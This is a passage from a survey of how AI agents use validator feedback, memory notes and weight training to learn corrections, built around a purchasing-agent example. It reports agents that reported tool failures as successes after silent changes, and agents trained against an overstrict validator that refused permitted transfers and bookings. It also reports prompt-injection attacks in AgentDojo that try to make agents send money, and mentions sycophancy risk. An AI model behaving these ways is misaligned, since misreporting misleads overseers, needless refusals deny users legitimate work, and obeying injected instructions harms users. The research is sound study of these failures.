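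ACE (agentic context engineering, 2025) keeps a playbook of guidance in the context and updates it as the agent gains experience. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) groups ACE with other methods that extract reusable knowledge from past attempts, and notes that these methods need something outside the agent to judge which attempts went better. The purchasing validator could do this for dates and codes. But it also accepted the order for gloves from a stationer, so a playbook based on its results might list Brightwell Stationers as a good supplier of gloves.

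Later work separated notes into *episodic memory*, which stores single cases, such as the glove order with its rejected and accepted dates, and *semantic memory*, which stores general rules, such as "write dates on order forms as YYYY-MM-DD". *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (Hassell, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on seven datasets. After an agent answered a question, a critic model saw the correct answer and wrote a critique explaining the case and giving a broader lesson. When a new question came, episodic memory gave the agent the five most similar stored cases with their critiques, and semantic memory gave it a single list of advice that summarized all the critiques.

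Episodic memory scored higher in 12 of 14 comparisons on two OpenAI models, by an average of 3.0 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and 8.6 for o4-mini. With the list of advice, o4-mini did worse than with no memory on all seven datasets, and its accuracy on a ranking task fell from 87.6% to 69.6%. Hassell and colleagues suggest that the summaries may have been too general to be useful. However, when Llama 4 Scout used critiques by o4-mini, the list scored higher than episodic memory on every dataset.

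The critiques did not always help either. On the three factual datasets, o4-mini did better when the similar cases came with only the correct answers, though it did slightly better with the critiques on the four datasets about individual users' tastes. A company's department codes are probably more like personal tastes than medical facts, because a model can't work them out from what it already knows.

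*ArcMemo* (2025) argues for general notes. A complete solution combines several ideas that may never occur together again, so the method stores each idea separately. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles, this raised the score from 55.17 to 59.33. This result may differ from that of Hassell and colleagues because their test questions came from the same datasets and often had a similar earlier case, whereas two grid puzzles seldom have the same full solution.

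### What Claude models chose to save

In November 2026, Anthropic published experiments on agent memory, including one that used Continual Learning Bench's questions about a database with hidden conventions. According to a news report on the experiments, *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only unverified guesses. Opus 5 was the first model to turn its wrong answers into verified rules, which it saved with earlier answers and warnings about pitfalls. The later Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 gained substantially from their notes.

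Saving an unverified guess can cause mistakes because a later session may read it as fact. After seeing the code LAB-20, the purchasing agent might save "the number is the department's floor". If it then invents OFF-10 for a first-floor office, the validator will reject the order. The agent could have avoided this by comparing its guess with the full list of codes.

Better instructions can make up for some of the difference between models. Lorica reports that older Claude models sometimes needed explicit instructions to read their notes, test their assumptions and save what they had verified. One such model's score rose from 0.364 to 0.641 with more explicit instructions.

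杨 reports that an instruction to save only failures reduced the benefit of memory. This matters for agents that learn from validators, because they receive a rejection message only when something has gone wrong. A list of rejected dates doesn't show which date the validator accepted. Zhang and Lin's workflow experiment fits this explanation, since the record of a failure helped the agent only when it included the repair.

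Anthropic also had models play the game Pokémon Red over thousands of steps. Claude Sonnet 3.7 recorded battles, items and characters indiscriminately. After 10,000 steps it had 413 files and one badge, and it was spending much of its effort searching its notes. Fable 5 kept only strategies, plans and verified rules, in nine files according to 杨 and ten according to Lorica. It won four badges. Opus 5.5 kept a short, regularly updated memory and finished the game.

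The comparison suggests that selective notes are more useful, but Fable 5 is also a much newer model and would probably play better with any notes. Giving Fable 5 the 413 files, or Sonnet 3.7 the nine, would show how much of the difference came from the notes.

### Notes that never arrive, or arrive and don't help

*Continual-ARC* (2026) measures whether an agent's notes save it work. The agent attempts a long series of grid puzzles, each in a separate conversation. Each type of puzzle returns later with a new grid, so the agent can reuse the method but not the answer. Wrong answers and requests for further examples use up a budget, and an unsolved puzzle counts as using the whole budget.

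Foma (2026), in *Told what to keep, they keep it*, summarizes the results for three ready-made harnesses running GPT-6 Luna. (Foma is an AI agent that itself runs on one of them, Hermes.) The three harnesses failed at different steps:

- Prime-agent left it to the model to save notes, and in 600 sessions the model never did.
- OpenClaw never promoted anything to its long-term memory.
- Hermes saved notes and loaded them on nearly all of the 175 occasions when a puzzle returned, but they contained general advice and saved no measurable effort.

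On 46 of those returns, Hermes loaded something that named the specific puzzle. It solved 52% of these, compared with 81% of the other 129, and used about twice as much of the budget. The comparison can't show whether the notes misled the model or the model wrote notes about the puzzles it found hardest.

The results improved when the researchers told the agents to save one program per type of puzzle, after checking it against the examples. With this instruction, all three harnesses saved between 17% and 62% of the effort that learning could have saved. A program is easier to check than advice, because the agent can run it and compare the output. The purchasing agent could save a small function that converts "14 March 2027" to 2027-03-14. Its choice of supplier is harder to check, because no simple test can show whether a shop suits a laboratory.

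Retrieval can also fail when the notes are good. Lorica describes a framework that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but selected only six memory entries, and did so before the next puzzle appeared. Puzzles with a stored rule came back 154 times, and the agent received the right rule on 40 of those occasions (26%). A purchasing harness that chooses its notes at the start of a session, before the first order arrives, would have the same problem.

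Searching for notes similar to the current request works poorly for format rules. Vahdat and Vaezipoor give the example of a rule to include "USD" with amounts of money, which has no similarity in meaning to a question about a company called Beta. The rule "Write dates as YYYY-MM-DD" has just as little in common with an order for "six chairs for the office". Vahdat and Vaezipoor's solution is to label format rules when saving them and load them at the start, before the request arrives.

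Storage can lose information as well, particularly when several agents share a memory. In a contract analysis task that Lorica describes, agents that updated one table at the same time kept 41 of 57 required facts. A rebuilt memory with a separate page for each contract captured all 57.

The last step is applying the note, which agents don't always do. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), one memory system gave the agent the correct, current value in 55 test episodes, and the agent acted on it in 30. A test of retrieval alone would count all 55 as successes. Even agents that received a clean transcript of everything so far ignored up to half of the relevant facts when a task involved several.

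### When the rule changes

Suppose that in June the company replaces the code LAB-20 with LAB-21. The agent's note about LAB-20, which had been useful for months, now causes every laboratory order to be rejected. If the agent adds a second note without removing the first, it will read both codes in each session.

Zhou and colleagues call the resulting loss *memory pollution* and measure it as

(success without memory − success with memory) / success without memory

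which is positive when the agent would do better with no notes. Their main experiment simulated an agent choosing tools for 160 tasks, repeated 50 times. Partway through, the tool that had worked stopped working and a different one took its place.

A memory that kept every note did well until the rule changed. While the rule was fully reversed, it succeeded on 21.0% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for no memory, a relative drop ("pollution") of about 0.32. Replacing old notes with newer ones did not help, because this version recorded only successes and kept failing as long as it followed the old note. TEPA, the researchers' own method, withdraws a note after repeated failures and keeps it in an archive. It succeeded on 95.0% of tasks, and most of its errors came just after the change.

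These runs used fixed programs instead of a language model, so the percentages don't show how often a real agent would follow an outdated note. In a separate test, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered questions from a memory in which newer facts contradicted older ones. It scored 58.3% when the memory kept everything and 89.0% when the memory kept only the latest fact about each subject. TEPA also scored 89.0%, so overwriting works as well as TEPA for simple facts.

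According to the paper, keeping everything is worse than having no memory when

ξη > b

where ξ is the chance that the agent sees the outdated note, η is the chance that it then follows the note, and b is the benefit from notes that are still correct. Suppose the LAB-20 note appears in 80% of sessions and the agent follows it half the time. That costs 40 percentage points of success, so the agent would be better off without its notebook unless the other notes add at least that much.

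Notes that are partly out of date can still be worth keeping. In *MemTransfer* (2026), agents had records of earlier routes to a target, and the researchers then blocked a route. Every agent did worse, but those with detailed records of past trips still outperformed those with only working memory. The records still had the right destination, even though the route was wrong. Likewise, deleting the purchasing agent's whole notebook in June would remove a date rule that is still correct along with the outdated code.

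The agent receives an error when LAB-20 disappears from the validator's list, but it would receive none if the company reassigned the code to another laboratory. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models on such silent changes and found that agents that had used a tool successfully had stopped checking its results and reported failures as successes after the change. Where the documentation was incomplete, they did worse than agents with no experience. The researchers tested most remedies only with the experience still in the conversation, so it is less clear how well the remedies would work for stored notes.

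### Reviewing notes between sessions

One way to maintain notes is to review them when the agent isn't working, which developers call *dreaming*. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced dreaming in May as a scheduled process that looks for patterns in past sessions and reorganizes the agent's memory. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new dreaming feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, the process reads the existing notes and up to 100 earlier sessions, then writes a new set of notes without duplicates or outdated entries. It leaves the old set intact, so a developer can compare the two.

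The review has an advantage over taking notes during the task because it can use the full record of what happened after a note was written. In Anthropic's Pokémon experiment, Claude had saved a wrong note about the position of a building near a mountain. Foma recounts that Claude followed the note away from the mountain and over a ledge it couldn't climb back up, which put it back on the route it had come from. During dreaming, Claude compared the note with the transcript, found the mistake and rewrote the note. It then got through the cave and reached the next city.

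This one episode doesn't show how often dreaming fixes a wrong note or damages a correct one. It also depended on a transcript that contradicted the note. A review of the purchasing agent's June sessions would show that LAB-20 was rejected and LAB-21 was accepted. It would not show that charging the office chairs to the laboratory was a mistake, because the validator accepted that order. Catching that mistake would require evidence from elsewhere, such as a complaint from the laboratory's manager.

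### Corrections about one company, tests on another

Vahdat and Vaezipoor tested agents from receiving a correction through to applying it in a later session. In their benchmark's 71 scenarios, an agent works as a financial analyst or in customer support. In a typical scenario, the agent analyzes a company called Acme, and a person corrects its approach. In a new session, the agent then gets a question about a different company, Beta. A GPT-4 judge scores how closely the agent follows the earlier correction.

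Their best system, forge_dc, uses a model to rewrite corrections as short commands with conditions attached. It also derives commands from the agent's own failed tool calls. The harness loads general commands at the start of a session and adds others when the data they apply to appears. All the systems below used Claude Opus 4.7 as the agent:

| What the harness adds to the new session | All 71 scenarios | The 10 on persistence | The 8 on scope |
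|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 8% | 50% |
| Facts extracted by Mem0, a memory product | 12% | 2% | 45% |
| Procedures extracted by Memp, a research method | 49% | 21% | 45% |
| Retrieved pieces of old sessions | 55% | 21% | 65% |
| Commands from forge_dc | 95% | 100% | 96% |

The scenarios on scope test whether a correction is applied only where it belongs, for example only with the user who made it. An agent without notes does fairly well on these because it has nothing to misapply. The 96% for forge_dc is some support for Zhang and Lin's proposal to store corrections with the conditions that make them valid. However, forge_dc differs from the other systems in several ways, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of storing the conditions.

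Adding a one-sentence reason to each command did not improve compliance on any model tested, and sometimes lowered it slightly. Vahdat and Vaezipoor say that a model given a reason sometimes evaluates it and decides to override the command. Overriding counts against a model in a compliance benchmark, but it could be useful if the command is wrong. For example, an agent that knew LAB-20 was for the laboratory's own purchases would have grounds to ignore the note when the office orders chairs.

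The researchers also recommend learning only from failures and corrections. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's result, but the two experiments had different goals. An agent that only has to follow corrections doesn't need notes about what already works, whereas an agent exploring an unfamiliar database can reuse its successful queries.

The 95% figure should be treated with some caution because the same team, at Georgian AI Lab, built the benchmark, the scoring rules, forge_dc and the adapted version of Memp. Mem0 is designed mainly to remember facts, so its low score on behavioral corrections isn't surprising, and a different configuration might raise it. The forge_dc result held up on five other models, where compliance ranged from 93% to 97%. The study is good evidence that the wording and timing of a note matter, but weaker evidence about how often a company's agent would follow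 its corrections. Each scenario also started with an empty memory, so the test didn't include the clutter that builds up over months of unrelated work.

### Has the agent learned, or has someone told it again?

Bronsdon writes that when ChatGPT remembers that a user is vegetarian, "the model itself hasn't learned anything". A separate system saved the fact and passes it to each new conversation. The harness for forge_dc does this by inserting a made-up exchange between a user and the assistant at the start of the session. Letta, by contrast, argues that the agent includes its notes, so an agent with better notes has learned.

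Deleting the notes can't show which reading is right, because both predict that the old mistakes will return. Giving the notebook to a fresh copy of the agent can't either, because every new session already does this. So within a single session, the model is following instructions in its context, as Bronsdon describes. Any argument that the agent learns has to be based on how those instructions came to be written and whether they improve.

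A useful comparison would give one purchasing agent its own notes and another the original rejection messages, saved word for word. If both did equally well on later orders, the agent's note-taking would have added nothing to a simple log. The evidence so far is mixed. Foma reports that most harnesses in Continual-ARC learned less than a simple method that stored each puzzle's examples. But in 54 of the Decision Context scenarios, agents complied 69% of the time when the original conversation was still in the context and 90% when forge_dc's commands were added. A separate model wrote those commands, so the improvement is attributable to the whole system, not to the agent that received the corrections.

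Another test is whether the agent improves on new kinds of task. Instructions can help with the cases they describe, but learning in a stronger sense should also help with some that they don't. In Continual-ARC, none of the harness-based methods improved the agent's performance on types of puzzle it had never met, even with the instruction to save checked programs. Their notes did make work on familiar puzzles more efficient.

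The company could also change a rule and check whether the agent updates its notes. After LAB-21 replaces LAB-20, the validator will reject the first laboratory order and list the new code. An agent that learns from this should replace its old note and get the next session's first order right, without a person editing the file. If it writes LAB-20 again every Monday and fixes it after each rejection, it still depends on the validator to correct it.

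## Training corrections into the weights

A developer who can train the model can put a correction into its weights instead of a notebook. Training can also aim to make the model better at using whatever rejection message it reads next. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. A model might learn the date format but still ignore a message about department codes. Another might repair every order after one rejection but still get the first order of each session wrong.

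In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with *reinforcement learning*, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. During training, the model tried a problem, read a critique by a much larger model and tried again. The researchers then tested its first attempts, with no critique. On Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about who is lying, the model solved 5.8% of problems before this training. Rewarding correct answers on both attempts raised the score to 35.2%, no better than the 37.3% from training without critiques. Training the model to give its corrected answer at the first attempt raised the score to 80.2%.

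The two aims sometimes overlap. On a puzzle called Binary Matrix, rewarding both attempts was enough to bring first-attempt accuracy to 95.0%, compared with 12.5% from training without critiques.

### How context distillation works

*Context distillation* trains a model to act without a piece of text as it would act with it. The method uses two copies of the same model, a *teacher* that has the hint in its context and a *student* that doesn't. For the purchasing agent it would go like this:

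1. The teacher reads the laboratory's request together with the rule about dates, and writes an order.
2. The developer records the probability that the teacher gave to each possible token along the way.
3. The student reads the request without the rule, and the developer records its probabilities at the same points in the same order.
4. Gradient descent changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

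A common measure of the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p(teacher) · log [p(teacher) / p(student)]

In an earlier invented example, the rejection message raised the probability of a year-first date from 10% to about 92%. If the date is a single choice between two formats, the gap is 0.92 log(0.92/0.10) + 0.08 log(0.08/0.90), or about 1.85 nats. If training closes the gap completely, the student will write the year-first date 92% of the time without the message in its context, and will make the teacher's error the other 8% of the time.

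*Memento No More* (Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to an agent built on Llama 3.1 70B. The agent answered questions about databases and documents in ToolQA and performed office tasks involving email, calendars and spreadsheets in OfficeBench. The first round of training distilled general material, such as descriptions of the tools and advice on using them.

The next two rounds distilled corrections. The agent attempted the training tasks without hints, and the researchers looked for recurring mistakes in its failed attempts. They described each kind of mistake, and another model used the descriptions to find every step where one occurred. At those steps they added a hint, such as a reminder to remove duplicate institutions from a list, and had the agent act again. The student then learned to take the better action without the hint. The researchers needed only 36 corrective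 hints for ToolQA and 24 for OfficeBench.

| Agent | Hints in the context | ToolQA | ToolQA, new question templates | OfficeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained | All | 88.4% | 74.7% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | All | 92.8% | 87.1% | 89.9% |
| Llama after round 1 | None | 91.8% | 79.7% | 82.8% |
| Llama after round 3 | None | 97.9% | 86.4% | 90.3% |

The best estimate of what the corrections added is the difference between rounds 1 and 3, which was 6.1 percentage points on familiar ToolQA templates and 6.7 on templates held out of training. The improvement therefore persisted without a note and transferred to new questions, although those questions used the same databases and tools. The later rounds also included some full records of the agent working with the original hints, so the corrections may not account for all of the improvement.

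In the first round, the researchers left a random tenth of the hint sections in the student's prompt, partly so that it would keep paying attention to instructions. When they removed every hint, success on OfficeBench after that round was 79.4%, compared with 82.8% when they kept a tenth. Success on ToolQA hardly changed.

### Using the error message as the hint

A validator's message can replace the human hint. In Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, a model writes a program and receives the output of its tests. The teacher is the same model with that feedback in its context. It doesn't write a new program. It recalculates how probable each token of the failed program is, now that the feedback is available. The training signal for a token is

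log π(token | task, feedback, program so far) − log π(token | task, program so far)

The signal is negative for tokens that the feedback made less likely, and training then makes those tokens less likely even without the feedback. In one example, a function returned the numbers from 1 to n and the feedback was "Don't include n." The signal fell mainly on the code that set the end of the range.

On recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, this training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9% to 48.8%. GRPO, a standard method that uses only the pass/fail result, reached 41.2%. The teacher could also see a correct program whenever the model had found one in another attempt, so error messages produced only part of the gain. In a shorter comparison, students reached 39.9% when the teacher had only the test output, 42.6% when it had only the correct program and 48.3% when it had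 both.

The training signal has the same form as Gumaan's corrective gain, with the opposite sign. If reading about a failure makes a model more likely to repeat it, this training should strengthen the mistake. Hübotter and colleagues did not test that prediction, but two of their results fit it. When they added the failed program to the teacher's context, 30.0% of the teacher's retries produced the same test output as the original, up from 10.1%, and the student's accuracy fell from 48.3% to 44.5%. The method also did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and its performance relative to GRPO improved with model size.

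The form of the feedback also matters. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found that training with critiques matched to the steps of the model's own reasoning scored 5.27 percentage points higher than training with a reference solution and 16.11 points higher than GRPO. A reference solution differs from the model's answer throughout, in both wording and approach, so the teacher pushes the student to change even its correct steps. A matched critique mainly affects the tokens where the reasoning fails.

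Song and colleagues instead had the model write a second answer after reading the critique, then trained it to produce the successful second answers in response to the original problem. Reinforcement learning usually compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of similar answers. If the critique is so helpful that every second answer is correct, their rewards all equal the average and the model learns nothing. The researchers therefore compared the second answers' rewards with the average for first answers, so the model could still learn until its first answers were correct too. Replacing the critique with a bare "correct" or "incorrect" made the method less effective.

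*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) describes a version for agents, in which the teacher judges an action after seeing its consequence and the student must choose the action without seeing it. For the glove order, the teacher would reassess the date 14/03/2027 after reading the rejection message. The student would learn from that judgment what to write before any message arrives.

### Training a model to use corrections

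Reinforcement learning from execution feedback (RLEF) was an early success at the second aim. Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave Llama models up to three attempts at each competitive programming problem. After a failed attempt, the model read the results of a few public tests. The reward was 1 if the final program passed a larger set of tests, including private ones whose results the model never saw, and −1 if it failed any of them. If the reward had depended only on the public tests, the model could have earned it by copying their expected outputs into its program.

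| Model | Three separate attempts, before → after | Three attempts with feedback, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8% → 9.7% | 10.5% → 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2% → 30.3% | 27.4% → 40.1% |

After training, the smaller model was better at using feedback but slightly worse without it. Before training, both models often resubmitted the same program despite a message identifying the error. When the trained models were given messages about an unrelated problem, their repairs succeeded much less often. This shows that they had learned to use the content of the messages as well as to try something different. The 70-billion-parameter model improved on two other programming benchmarks, from 75.0% to 80.4% and from 70.2% to 72.2%.

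Klissarov and colleagues trained the same skill using conversation instead of test output. They turned problems with checkable answers into dialogues between a student and a teacher, which can be copies of the same model. The teacher has the reference solution or the results of hidden tests, and is instructed to guide the student without revealing the answer. A program checks the student's answer. If it is wrong, the teacher comments on the mistake and the student tries again with the whole conversation in its context.

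The student receives a reward of 1 if it reaches the correct answer before the limit on turns, and 0 otherwise. A correct fourth answer earns as much as a correct first one, so the student has no extra incentive to be right before it receives help. If teachers gave away answers, the student could earn the reward by copying. The researchers checked for revealed answers with a text search and a model acting as judge, which together flagged 0.3% of cases on average.

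They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems alone. On HardMath2, a difficult set of applied mathematics problems, it then came close to the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro when both received several rounds of feedback. The researchers also tested it outside mathematics, first with a teacher and then on tasks without one, where the model had to respond to a game, a simulated user or some other environment. These are some of the scores:

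| Test | Untrained | Trained on single answers | Trained on dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI), with a teacher | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Programming (Codeforces), with a teacher | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Language puzzles (Linguini), with a teacher | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |
| Maze navigation, no teacher | 75.0 | 78.4 | 87.5 |
| Circuit decoding, no teacher | 17.9 | 31.9 | 26.4 |
| Code editing (Aider), no teacher | 21.3 | 12.2 | 18.7 |

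The skill transferred, though unevenly. With a teacher, the average gain was about seven points, mostly from the language puzzles. On the ten tasks without a teacher, the average gain was about five points, and the model trained on dialogues beat both of the others on seven of them.

This result shows that the ability to revise an answer transferred, but not that any particular correction lasts. Klissarov and colleagues say that turning such short-term adaptation into long-term knowledge remains unsolved. They also ask whether the training could encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Their teachers had the correct answer or test results, so there was little reason to doubt their feedback, but a buyer who corrects a purchase order may be mistaken.

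The researchers also trained a student to predict the teacher's comments. The student could criticize and revise its own answers at test time, and it did better alone than with the informed teacher. In Song and colleagues' experiments, learning to predict critiques also improved first attempts, to 88.0% on Knights and Knaves.

### Learning from a validator's verdicts

In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) chose training examples using the verdicts of a validator that permits or denies each tool call. Yu ran the experiments in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks for a user while some of the data they read contains an attacker's instructions, such as to send money to a stranger. The experiments used three AgentDojo suites (banking, travel and workspace), each with its own tasks and tools. For each suite, Yu wrote a one-page policy, which a program compiled into rules for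 the validator.

The model, Qwen3-8B, attempted the training tasks several times with the validator switched off. Yu then used the validator to check the records for rule violations. Yu first trained the model on attempts that had completed the user's task without a violation. Yu then paired those attempts with rule-breaking attempts at the same task, which were cut off just after the forbidden call, and trained the model to prefer the compliant ones. The model never read a rejection message during the attempts or the training.

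On new tasks from the same suites, the share of attempts with a violation fell from 37.2% to 10.3%, and successful attacks fell from 12.4% to 0.5%. When Yu used failures that broke no rule as the bad examples, 31.9% of attempts still contained a violation. So the improvement depended on the verdicts, not just on practice with good and bad examples.

To test transfer, Yu trained the model on banking and travel only, then tested it on workspace tasks. Violations fell from 34.8% to 16.7% of attempts, close to the 14.1% for a model that had trained on all three suites. Most of the reduction involved two tools that the workspace and travel suites share:

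| Workspace tool | Also in the travel suite | Attempts with a violation, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a calendar event | Yes | 22.6% | 8.3% |
| Send an email | Yes | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| Delete an email | No | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Delete a file | No | 3.9% | 8.3% |

Yu interprets this as a tendency, common to the policies, to avoid acting on a target that the user did not name. The paper claims "measurable transfer, not general policy semantics", because one attempt in six still broke a rule. The difference between tools supports this caution, since a model that understood the policy should also have become more careful about deleting files. However, deletions were rare enough that the increase there may be noise.

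The test also came from a single training run, and the suites shared the two tools and two of the conditions in their rules. Yu had written the workspace policy with that suite's attacks in mind, so the workspace tasks influenced the validator's design even though the experiment kept them out of training. For the purchasing agent, the closest comparison is a new form that uses the same date field. The results are much weaker evidence about a form with a field the agent has never seen.

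### Costs of changing the weights

Training on one task can make a model worse at others. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 1,200 training runs with two small models. Ordinary training on correct answers usually taught the new task best, but when it did, it lowered scores on general benchmarks by 3 to 21 percentage points. Most versions of self-distillation lowered those scores less for the same amount of learning. Hübotter and colleagues found that the average score on four other tests fell slightly, from 43.5 to 42.4. Alakuijala and colleagues found no clear loss in programming or school mathematics, the only two general abilities they tested.

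In many of these methods, the teacher's weights gradually follow the student's, so the teacher improves as the student does. In one of Zuin and colleagues' comparisons, this added 42 points on the new task and lost 0.6 points elsewhere. But the teacher also picks up the student's mistakes and passes them back to the student. When the teacher's weights followed too quickly, Qwen2.5-7B ended up no better at any of the five new tasks than before training, and sometimes worse.

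Two of those tasks contradicted what the models had already learned. In one, they had to do arithmetic in base nine without being told to, and in the other, every compass direction was rotated by 90 degrees. The models learned both, so training can override a strong habit such as writing the day first. It can presumably also teach a wrong rule, since the student learns to match the teacher whether or not the hint is true.

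Suppose the company trains its agent to use LAB-20, then replaces the code with LAB-21 in June. Someone can update a notebook by editing one line, but to update trained weights the developer has to train again or restore an older version, which also discards everything the model has learned since. The developer could put the new code in the context, but Kossen and colleagues found, using labeled examples, that models can struggle to overcome preferences from training. None of these training studies measured how hard it is to remove a wrong correction. Until one does, it seems sensible to train in rules that rarely change, such as the date format, and keep department codes in a file.

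A validator's errors can enter the weights along with its rules. Yu's validator sometimes refused actions that the user had requested. It made this error in 26 of the 71 successful training attempts that it marked as violations, and Yu's method excluded those 26 from the good examples. The agent also learned to avoid some tools. Permitted money transfers fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 attempts on new banking tasks. On travel tasks that required creating or changing something, success fell from 64.3% to zero.

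In a separate airline test, the same kind of preference training produced an agent that never changed a booking in 60 simulated conversations. It broke no rules and still passed 31.7% of the tests, presumably those that needed no change, compared with 40.0% for the model it started from.

Yu recommends running the untrained agent's records through the validator before training, to find legitimate requests that the validator refuses. This check can't find bad actions that the validator permits. For example, Yu's validator allowed payments to anyone already in the account's history, even when the instruction came from an attacker. Yu also had the benchmark's separate test of whether the agent had completed the user's task. A company without such a test would have to rely on the validator alone, so the order for gloves from Brightwell Stationers would enter the training data as a good example.

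## How feedback loops are evaluated

A company testing its purchasing agent might count how many orders the validator eventually accepts. Suppose each attempt at an order has a 40% chance of being accepted, and the harness allows five attempts but sends no error messages. The chance that at least one attempt passes is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, even though the agent has learned nothing and is as likely to fail on its fifth attempt as on its first.

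A retry can also pass because the error message contains the answer. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models write Python programs that had to pass a set of tests. In 15 of the 100 tasks, the tests called a function that the prompt never named. In one of these, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a function to check several bank accounts and named it `below_zero_main`. The error message showed a call to `any_account_below_zero`, so Sonnet changed the name, kept the logic and passed. Sonnet needed the message to learn the missing name, but learned nothing about programming from it. The researchers excluded these 15 tasks when they compared models.

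### Pass@K and Seq@K

The usual measure of success over several attempts is Pass@K, which gives the model no feedback. Yen and colleagues propose Seq@K, which gives it feedback after every failure. Both allow up to K attempts at each of N tasks and count a task as solved if any attempt passes:

score = (1/N) Σᵢ E[max(V(Yᵢ₁), …, V(Yᵢ_K))]

Here Yᵢₜ is attempt t at task i, and V is 1 if the validator accepts the attempt and 0 if it doesn't. E is the average over the randomness in the model's choice of words. The measures differ in what the model reads before each attempt:

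Pass@K: Yᵢₜ ~ π(· | task)

Seq@K: Yᵢₜ ~ π(· | task, earlier attempts, feedback on them)

If pᵢ is the chance that a single attempt at task i passes, and pᵢₜ is the chance that attempt t passes after all the earlier ones have failed, the formulas become

Pass@K = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K]

Seq@K = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ₁)(1 − pᵢ₂) ⋯ (1 − pᵢ_K)]

Suppose the purchasing agent has a 40% chance of success on every first attempt. Its Pass@3 is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. If rejection messages raise its chance to 70% on the second and third attempts, its Seq@3 is 1 − 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 95%. If the messages confuse the agent and lower its chance to 20%, its Seq@3 is 62%. That is worse than the 78% it would reach without feedback, but it looks like an improvement when compared only with the 40% of a single attempt. Evaluations therefore need to report Pass@K alongside Seq@K.

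Measuring Pass@K requires running independent attempts, because the average success rate of single attempts isn't enough to calculate it. For example, if the agent always succeeds on 40% of orders and always fails on the rest, Pass@K stays at 40% however many attempts the agent gets.

### How feedback changes the comparison between models

Yen and colleagues tested 16 models on seven sets of tasks, though no set included every model. Feedback brought the models closer together on one set and moved them further apart on others:

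| Tasks | Models | Gap between best and worst, Pass@5 | Gap between best and worst, Seq@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF (following complex instructions) | 7 | 33.3 points | 6.7 points |
| MBPP Pro (programming) | 4 | 18.5 points | 31.1 points |
| HumanEval Pro (programming) | 4 | 10.8 points | 51.7 points |

On AdvancedIF, the feedback gave a verdict on every requirement. All seven models then solved between 93% and 100% of the 30 tasks, so there was little room left for a gap, and 6.7 points is a difference of two tasks. The wider gap on MBPP Pro could be noise. The change on HumanEval Pro is larger than chance would explain, and the scores of the individual models show where it came from:

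| Model | Five attempts, no feedback | Five attempts, told only that the program failed | Five attempts, shown failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

Gemini 3 Flash was the weakest model without feedback and the second strongest when given test details. Sonnet gained 26 points when told only that its program had failed, probably because it could find the cause on its own.

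The jump to 97.5% is harder to interpret. The feedback showed up to two failed tests, usually with the expected output, and the same tests decided whether the next program passed. Yen and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback reveals part of what the tests check. They also removed only one kind of defective task, so some remaining tests may require details missing from the prompt. If so, part of the gain would again come from filling gaps in the instructions. A second set of tests, kept out of the feedback, would help show whether the repaired programs were generally correct.

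Seq@K is useful to a company choosing a model even if it doesn't measure learning. The researchers simulated a developer who tries four models on ten programming tasks, picks the best, and then uses it with feedback on other tasks. On HumanEval Pro, models chosen by Pass@5 solved 70.8% of the later tasks on average, compared with 96.8% for those chosen by Seq@3. Testing with Seq@3 also cost about a fifth less, because feedback often helped models succeed early, which ended the run.

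The score depends heavily on the number of attempts allowed. On Domain Knowledge Reasoning, which tests whether a model can apply specialist knowledge from its prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 0% of 30 tasks on the first attempt, 17% within two attempts and 50% within five. A harness that stops after one retry would miss most of that improvement.

Across 26 pairs of model and benchmark, Pass@5 and Seq@5 correlated at 0.68. Most of this correlation seems to come from the first attempt, which is nearly the same under both measures. The gains from attempts two to five correlated at −0.08. The researchers conclude that using feedback is a separate ability from producing a good answer by chance. The evidence is suggestive at best, because 11 of the 26 pairs gained nothing from extra independent attempts, and the interval for the correlation between gains runs from −0.47 to 0.31.

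### What goes wrong between attempts

A score doesn't show why a retry failed. In the programming tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were exact copies of the program that had just failed, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. On the bank account task, Qwen identified the mismatch in function names but described it as an error in the prompt and kept the old name, and its last program was identical to its first.

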